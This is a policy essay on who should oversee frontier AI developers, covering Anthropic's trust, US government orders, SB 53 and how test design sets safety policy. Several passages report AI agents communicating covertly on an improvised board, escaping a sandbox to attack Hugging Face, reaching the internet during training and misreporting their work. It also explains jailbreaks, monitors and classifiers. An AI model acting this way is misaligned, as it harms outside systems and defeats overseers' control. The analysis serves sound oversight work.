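The trust might be able to remove directors just by signing a document, because Delaware law lets stockholders act in writing without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, and the trust is the only holder of its class of stock. Finding replacements is much harder. They would need to understand the dispute, have no serious conflicts of interest, and be willing in their first week to confront the managers of a company worth about $1.2 trillion.

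The new directors could not promise the trustees a particular vote. They would have to examine the evidence themselves and might decide that the old board was right. Meanwhile, the founders and employees could try to overrule the trust, or senior staff could threaten to resign. If the new board wanted a delay but missed the deadline, it could still withdraw the model from Anthropic's servers.

A sensible board would probably give way earlier and spend another two weeks on tests, because the delay would do less harm than a public fight. It would do so only if the directors believed that the trustees would replace them. The trustees also bear the burden of stopping a release, since it goes ahead unless they persuade the board or replace its members in time. Under a consent clause, the company would have to wait for the trustees' answer before going ahead.

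A right to postpone any release by 30 days would suit the trust better than a full veto. It would give the trustees time to get an outside review and, if necessary, choose new directors, while leaving the final decision to the board. The trustees could prepare by keeping a list of vetted candidates and filling empty seats quickly.

### Critics of the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the listing, made the basic case against the arrangement. Anthropic had not published the trust's full terms, stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and the company had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The post also argued that even well-meaning drafters could have written an agreement that left the trustees without practical power, because they had to protect the trust against people with huge sums at stake.

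The prospectus confirms the trust's right to elect a board majority, and ordinary investors can't outvote the founders. But that right gives the trust much less influence if another contract limits whom it can choose. In October, loops pointed out that the trust appeared to be a party to a Voting Agreement, which might oblige it to appoint certain people. Neither that document nor the trust agreement was public at the time. Publishing both in full would let outsiders check whether the trustees are free to choose directors and who can overrule them.

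Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The current trustees' backgrounds support that view. They know a lot about health, national security, economics and physics, but none is mainly known for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Trustees can choose good directors without that background, but would find it harder to decide in ten days whether the board had misjudged a model.

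The criticism that others can change the trust's powers is harder to assess, because it is sensible to have some way of correcting mistakes. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that such things are rarely right the first time. According to a Harvard law paper that Fortune described in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but has not resolved the tension between mission and profit. The main objection now is to who holds the override. If founders and employees can use it whenever they agree, they can remove the trustees' powers during a dispute about their own work. Anthropic could keep the override but require an independent body to confirm that the trustees had acted improperly, or it could delay any change until the dispute over a release was settled.

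## Government orders, contracts and reviews without a shareholding

Anthropic's trustees would struggle to stop a release due in ten days, but on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made the company withdraw two models worldwide in a single evening. The government owned no shares in Anthropic and chose none of its directors. The Trump administration also used requests, contracts and a voluntary review scheme to influence developers that year, and it did not always want them to be more careful.

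### The export-control order

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

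Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, the technique gave attackers no help they couldn't get from other models.

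Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI found both extraordinarily strong.

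On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for selected American organisations. Four days later he told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model. That ended a standoff of 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the order added. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

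Keeping powerful hacking tools away from hostile states is a policy aim, but the dispute ended with a change to one classifier, an operational decision that Anthropic's engineers would normally make themselves. The change also affected how many harmless requests Fable would refuse.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it tell a particular company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing such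 a risk, but it knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer sends Fable a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access, which suggests that existing law did not.

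Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. The essay finds this unpersuasive because, under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though an engineer might laboriously work out the original code from it.

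An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, which probably left a court little reason to settle the question. Officials could therefore try the same argument again.

Export law was also a poor fit for the problem, because the order covered only foreigners and an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily. The order stopped everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

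### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed ten days before the letter, created a milder procedure. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

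An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that by May all five leading American developers had already agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

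Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it began a preview for about 20 partners, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026).

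OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version found flaws in two web browsers' code but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted a short delay as the best route to a wide release, but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

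CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a green light, but a White House official objected, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the executive order, just as Michael Howard could truthfully say that he had given no instruction about the governor of Parkhurst. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and may have feared the consequences of refusing. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicted that the review would be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk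 its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

The administration finished the review framework by early August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive". Outsiders could not tell what standard the model had to meet, and companies did not have to disclose whether they had taken part. The Treasury's annual letter to the Bank of England is useful partly because anyone can read it. Some details of a hacking test should stay secret, but the government could publish its deadlines, its grounds for concern and the names of the models it had reviewed.

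On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light-touch approach, which Trump called "self-policing". The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and set up an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. This committee would resemble OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but without a foundation's contract or a state's agreement behind it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

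The companies plan to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### The Pentagon's pressure to loosen limits

Earlier in the year, another part of the same government had punished Anthropic for having too many restrictions. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. These were its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control.

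The Pentagon refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. The Pentagon then ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

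Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under the one that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. Anthropic had openly enforced restrictions on how customers could use its product, and the judge did not consider this the act of an adversary. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech.

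On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). It also rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not Anthropic's public statements about safety.

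Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she warned, the government could apply the label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

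The Pentagon had good reason to worry about relying on Claude if Anthropic could change which lawful tasks the model would perform. Elected governments also have a better claim than a company to decide how their armed forces operate. But the Pentagon could have bought a different model without declaring Anthropic a security risk. And under the majority's reading, a refusal trained into a model for safety reasons can help justify that label.

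Anyone who gives a state power over AI safety should therefore consider that the state may want fewer limits than the company does. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude, and the Commerce Department wanted stronger limits on foreigners' use, so the two demands were compatible. A government with a golden share could combine them by withholding consent for a commercial release until the developer dropped its restrictions on military use. A consent clause that allowed refusal only on published safety grounds would make this harder, though officials could still propose the exchange privately.

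Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the Pentagon's pressure. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. A developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

### The case against improvising

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticised the June letter as a one-off private order that left the industry and the public unsure what the threat was. Nobody knew whether other developers' models had the same weakness or would face the same treatment. Some observers suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. When Trump signed the executive order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned that the government could use its role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with it.

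The evidence of favouritism is mixed. The administration also restricted OpenAI's model, so Anthropic was not its only target. But it sent OpenAI a request before the launch, and OpenAI helped plan a limited preview, while it sent Anthropic an order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon that took effect immediately.

The government's defence is that it faced a new danger without a law designed for it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* had pointed out in April that no American regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing an earlier Mythos model widely. If officials believed that a model already on sale could help foreign intelligence services break into important systems, they could not realistically wait for Congress. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the department was using the tools it had, and that more tailored rules might follow.

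This justifies a short emergency pause better than it justifies what came afterwards. The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, partly because it thinks regulation would slow the United States in its competition with China. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned that large companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. These are reasonable concerns about what a law should contain, but they do not explain why the government kept its testing standards secret.

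### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets duties in advance and lets companies decide how to meet them. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using models internally, but the law doesn't set any capability thresholds itself.

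A company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. It normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

The most unusual provision lets California's attorney general sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. The state can therefore enforce the company's promises without having to devise better tests or safeguards. The attorney general still has to prove the breach, which is easier if the company promised to "test every model for 30 days" than if it promised to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

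SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law also gives the state no power to halt a release.

A company can also avoid a breach by loosening its framework first. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. That duty would not have stopped OpenAI from rewriting its framework during the Astra decision.

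The reporting rule has a similar gap. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might have fallen outside the rule unless OpenAI's models had deceived the company in this way. A remit that relied on near misses would need a broader definition of an incident.

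### The companies' federal proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for a federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes using the state laws as a base and adding annual outside audits. CAISI would also have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, so SB 53 would probably lose most of its force.

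Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes further and would require large developers to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. An independent evaluator would examine the models and the company's confidential risk report, then publish its own view.

A government agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required documents
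- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to limit these powers. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders available in an emergency, or it might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat similar models alike, and developers could get quick court review.

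An evaluator might find that a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, even with its safeguards on. SB 53 would then require the company to publish a summary of the assessment and obey its own framework, which might still permit release. Under OpenAI's plan, the company would also have to explain publicly why it was rejecting CAISI's advice. The agency Anthropic proposes could try to have the model restricted.

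The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the difference over blocking sharp, and notes that most of what OpenAI's system would need does not exist yet. Anthropic's plan has the same problem, since it depends on a supply of qualified evaluators that the company admits does not exist. The plan also leaves "significant risk" undefined. Unless lawmakers or the agency defined the term, evaluators would be making a policy decision about how much risk the public should accept.

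Anthropic published its plan days before the government ordered it to withdraw Fable. Its objection to the order was consistent with the plan, because Anthropic had asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But its proposed limits could be too tight in an emergency. If the agency could act only on an evaluator's finding, it might have to wait while criminals used a jailbreak that the agency's own experts had already confirmed. A better rule would let the agency impose a short suspension on its own evidence, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a few days.

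### Public powers and shareholder rights compared

The table compares the public tools with the two main shareholder rights.

| Tool | Legal basis | Speed | Court review | Publicity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Federal law, disputed for online access | Hours | After the order takes effect | Private letter, which Bloomberg published | One named company |
| Voluntary review | Executive order and agreements | Up to 30 days | Little for a court to review | Standards kept secret | Companies that take part |
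| Supply-chain designation | Federal purchasing laws | Days to impose, months to carry out | Yes, with conflicting results | Public | One supplier and contractors using its products |
| SB 53 | State law | Slow, because a lawsuit follows a breach | A court decides on penalties | Public frameworks, confidential incident reports | All large developers it covers |
| Golden share or consent right | Charter or contract | Immediate, because the company must wait | Depends partly on the terms | Charters public, contracts often secret | One company |
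| Power to choose directors | Charter | Usually weeks or months | Courts can enforce directors' duties | Appointments usually public | One company |

A consent right requires the company to get the holder's approval before it acts. The Commerce Department, by contrast, intervened after Fable had been on sale for three days, and only because Amazon's researchers had found something. Governments can create the same duty by law, but a legislature must pass the law, while a company can grant a consent right by contract within weeks.

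Court review protects developers less than the table suggests. Anthropic complied with the export order and negotiated, while a customer sued. A company losing sales every day will often prefer to settle quickly, even if it has a good legal argument. The appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation nearly seven months after Hegseth made it, when the 180 days for removing Claude had already passed. Deadlines and written reasons at the start would help a developer more than a right to sue later.

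Public law's clearest advantage over a golden share is that it can cover several developers at once. A statute could impose the same delay on Anthropic and OpenAI, while a golden share in Anthropic would not slow OpenAI.

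## Why technical safety judgements blur the distinction

Overseers need to know which of a developer's decisions to reserve for themselves, whether they rely on a statute, a golden share or the power to choose directors. The four tests drawn from coal, central banking and prisons are harder to apply to AI because technical decisions may also set safety policy. An engineer who picks the number of trials in an evaluation may be deciding how much risk the company accepts, and a decision that looks small and reversible may turn out within days to be large and irreversible.

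### How Astra became Critical

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study. As with releases, the group recommends, the chief executive decides and the SSC oversees. The group also determines whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

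OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the provisional rating to the night of 6 August, when the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI spent the next three weeks collecting evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both.

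To count as Critical, a model must be able to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish. Someone had to decide that the browser, the operating system and the benchmarks added up to "many", which was a cautious reading. A company in more of a hurry could have asked for further examples and meanwhile left Astra at High, with weaker safeguards.

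How a company handles uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a safety threshold may matter more than where it sets the threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not show that it hadn't, which OpenAI describes as "an abundance of caution". An overseer would want to require the company to do this whenever it is in that position.

The judgement on safeguards was even less constrained, because OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no safeguard standard for Critical models. OpenAI had expected to write one before it built such a model. On 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. The same people decided which safeguards a Critical model needed and judged that Astra had them. Not For Private Gain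 objects that the company was improvising.

In tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had classifiers and access limits to catch what the model let through, so the other 8.5% doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed. Nobody reading the framework in July could have said whether a 91.5% refusal rate would be enough.

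### Sixty trials or three hundred

A remit could try to solve this by setting a numerical limit. Suppose it forbids the release of any model that succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated power company, in more than 1% of attempts. The developer's testers run 60 trials, and the model fails at the task every time.

At the usual 95% confidence, 60 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 5%, so they don't show that the model's rate is below 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. To rule out rates above 1%, the testers need 299 failures in a row. When every trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the success rate.

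| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance that a model with a 3% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 54% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 0.01% |

With 60 trials, a model at three times the legal limit passes about one time in six. If testers stop at 60 because trials are expensive, they loosen the policy roughly fivefold, even though its wording stays the same.

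The remit must also specify who has the burden of proof. If the company may release a model unless someone proves that its rate is above 1%, 60 failed attempts are enough. If the company must prove that the rate is below 1%, it must run about 240 more trials.

If a single success means failure, requiring more trials also makes the test more likely to block acceptable models. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would succeed at least once in 300 trials about 78% of the time, so the test would usually block it even though it complied with the policy. The testers could allow one success, but they would then need about 475 trials to support the same claim. An overseer who sets only a 1% limit hasn't decided how many acceptable models to delay in order to catch a dangerous one.

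The quality of the trials matters as much as the number. Three hundred attempts at the same puzzle reveal little about other targets, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A limit on the success rate per attempt is also much weaker than it sounds, because attackers can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

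OpenAI's evidence on Astra illustrates the problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in its announcement. Ten would have been enough to show that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, because a model with a 56% attack rate would almost never abstain ten times in a row. Ten would have been far too few to show that Astra's rate was below 1%.

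### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

Most of the decisions that led to the July 2026 break-in looked minor when OpenAI's staff made them. The company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the risk, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains. This is sensible if something else contains the model, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered riskier.

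In May a team noticed that AI agents on separate tasks were leaving messages for each other on an improvised board, but did not grasp the significance. Engineers also saw some unauthorised internet traffic that month. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relays a UN scientific panel's account that the engineers did not understand the traffic's wider meaning until an audit in July.

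On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. Staff repaired it, which also wiped the message board, and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible.

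An overseer should have decided whether to run dangerous tests without monitors, because the decision covered a whole class of tests, was made in advance, and left OpenAI relying heavily on one barrier. An overseer can ask what happens if the sandbox fails without understanding hacking. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably makes the new system look better than it is, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong, but 30 hours is a wide margin.

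The signs in May were a matter for engineers, who needed a rule about whom to tell. The advice of 27 June is a harder case. It concerned a single test, and an overseer could hardly have joined the responders' discussion. But the overseer could have ruled beforehand that a test must stop if agents seem to have bypassed their isolation, and stay stopped until someone outside the testing team clears it. Under that rule, the responders would have had to justify continuing the test.

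The restart on 7 July most deserved an overseer's time. Three days had passed since the crash, so nobody needed an answer within half an hour, and waiting another week would have done little harm compared with what followed. However, a committee that knew only that a server had crashed and staff had patched it would probably have approved the restart. Involving the committee would have helped only if that had led someone to ask why the server crashed and connect the answer to the signs in May and June.

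The California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its lawsuit. That was harder to see in June, when different teams held different pieces of the evidence. But one OpenAI employee admitted afterwards that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that the company had enough warnings to justify a general rule.

### The pauses and the safety cases

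After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared the paused work one workload at a time. The stop was plainly a policy decision and each clearance was an operational one, but the security standard for clearance determined how long the pause would last.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believes its guardrails prevent the kinds of behaviour that might require one. Yet when Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Those incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, so Anthropic may have been right to continue,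 but each company judged its own evidence by its own standard.

The September incident tested OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, which was only weeks old. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet and began sending questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

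In this case the division of labour was sound but poorly executed. An overseer who had set the 30-minute rule could have demanded an explanation for the delay without having an opinion on the training run.

OpenAI had kept a few connections to its training systems for routine purposes such as logging and authentication. When it set AI agents to attack these connections, they found weaknesses in almost every one, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models with no live internet access. Whether to leave a logging connection open is plainly an operational decision, yet a few such decisions had determined whether the models were contained.

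A safety case can expose choices like these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In its safety case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Only the second assumption was correct. A director could read and challenge both assumptions because they fit in one sentence.

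OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. The guidelines suggest that serious alerts should pause a run automatically, and that developers should set blocking thresholds for models that recognise when someone is testing them. They cover only this stage of training, not later use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November OpenAI added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the conclusions of its safety reviews between stages, with the SSC overseeing them.

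A natural way to divide the work would be for the overseer to approve the main claim, the confidence it requires and the assumptions behind it, while staff gather the evidence. But staff also write the list of assumptions, and an overseer is unlikely to notice if one is missing.

A developer can describe the same decision as a product decision at one time and a safety decision at another. Soon after the September pause, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and more prone to exceed its instructions. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman put this in the "normal course" category because the model would not have been good for users. By November, OpenAI was citing the same decision as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, but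 OpenAI's directors may consider profit in a product decision and not in a safety decision, so whoever labels the decision also determines which legal standard applies.

### Applying the four tests

The table puts these decisions through the tests of generality, timing, ends and reversibility. The choice of 60 trials comes from the worked example.

| Decision | General? | Set in advance? | Fixes ends? | Small and reversible? | Who decided |
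|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the Critical threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversible, not small | OpenAI's leadership |
| Rating Astra Critical | No | No | Partly | Reversible, not small | Leadership, on advice |
| Choosing 60 trials | Yes, if reused | Yes | In effect | Looks like it | Testers |
| Testing hacking without monitors | Yes | Yes | In effect | Looked like it | OpenAI |
| Advising on 27 June not to stop | No | No | No | Looked like it | Incident responders |
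| Restarting on 7 July | No | No | No | Looked like it | OpenAI's staff |
| Training without live internet | Yes | Yes | No | Reversible, not small | OpenAI |

The Critical threshold is clearly policy by every test. The tests give conflicting results for the number of trials and the missing monitors. Both were general and set in advance, which suggests policy, but both looked like small technical settings that anyone could change later. They also fixed the level of acceptable risk, though the people who chose them may not have thought of it that way.

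Astra's rating was operational by the test of generality because it was about one model. But it also established what OpenAI means by "many" systems, and the company's next rating will probably follow it. In that way the rating also made policy, much as court decisions in individual cases do.

The tests agree again about 27 June and 7 July, but the result is uncomfortable because they classify the decisions with the worst consequences as operational. The older cases suggested that an owner should take decisions that set goals in advance or would be very hard to undo. That rule fails here because nobody knew what would be hard to undo. Unlike an interest-rate change, a test of a dangerous model can be reversed only while the sandbox holds, and whether it will hold is a technical judgement.

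A better version of the fourth test would measure how bad the result would be if staff were wrong about containment. By that measure, the restart was a large decision, even though the staff who made it had good reason to think they had fixed the server.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British government made a similar mistake about software at a company it owned. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Its errors made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people, most of them in cases the Post Office itself had prosecuted.

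In May 2010 Alan Bates, who led a group of sub-postmasters, asked the new postal affairs minister, Ed Davey, for a meeting. Davey declined. In his letter, he called Horizon's integrity "an operational and contractual matter" for the Post Office and said the government kept the company at arm's length so that it could run its business without interference. Davey met Bates that October, but accepted the Post Office's assurances that the system was sound. He later told Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry that officials had drafted the letter and that the Post Office had misled him.

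The government had formal power, since it owned the whole company and had an official on the board from 2012. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that the early version was "not remotely robust".

Davey was right that finding bugs was not a minister's job. But the Post Office had also decided how reliable a computer system must be before it could use the system's figures to prosecute people. That was a general policy about the acceptable risk of convicting innocent people, and the harm to those imprisoned could not be undone. A minister could have asked how often Horizon was wrong and how the Post Office knew, just as someone overseeing an AI developer can ask how many trials were run when a safety test finds no failures.

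The inquiry also heard that in 2015 Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a minister uneasy about the answers she was getting, asked the Post Office's incoming chairman, Tim Parker, to look into the matter. He commissioned a review by the barrister Jonathan Swift, who recommended further work on Horizon. Parker told the inquiry that, on legal advice, he did not give Swift's report to the rest of the board. The minister did not receive the full report either, and had no right to see it. The further work stopped in 2016 after sub-postmasters sued.

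Unlike with Horizon, warnings about AI may last weeks instead of years, and there may be no outsider like Alan Bates to raise them. An overseer who waits for complaints could therefore act too late.

### Writing policy in measurable terms

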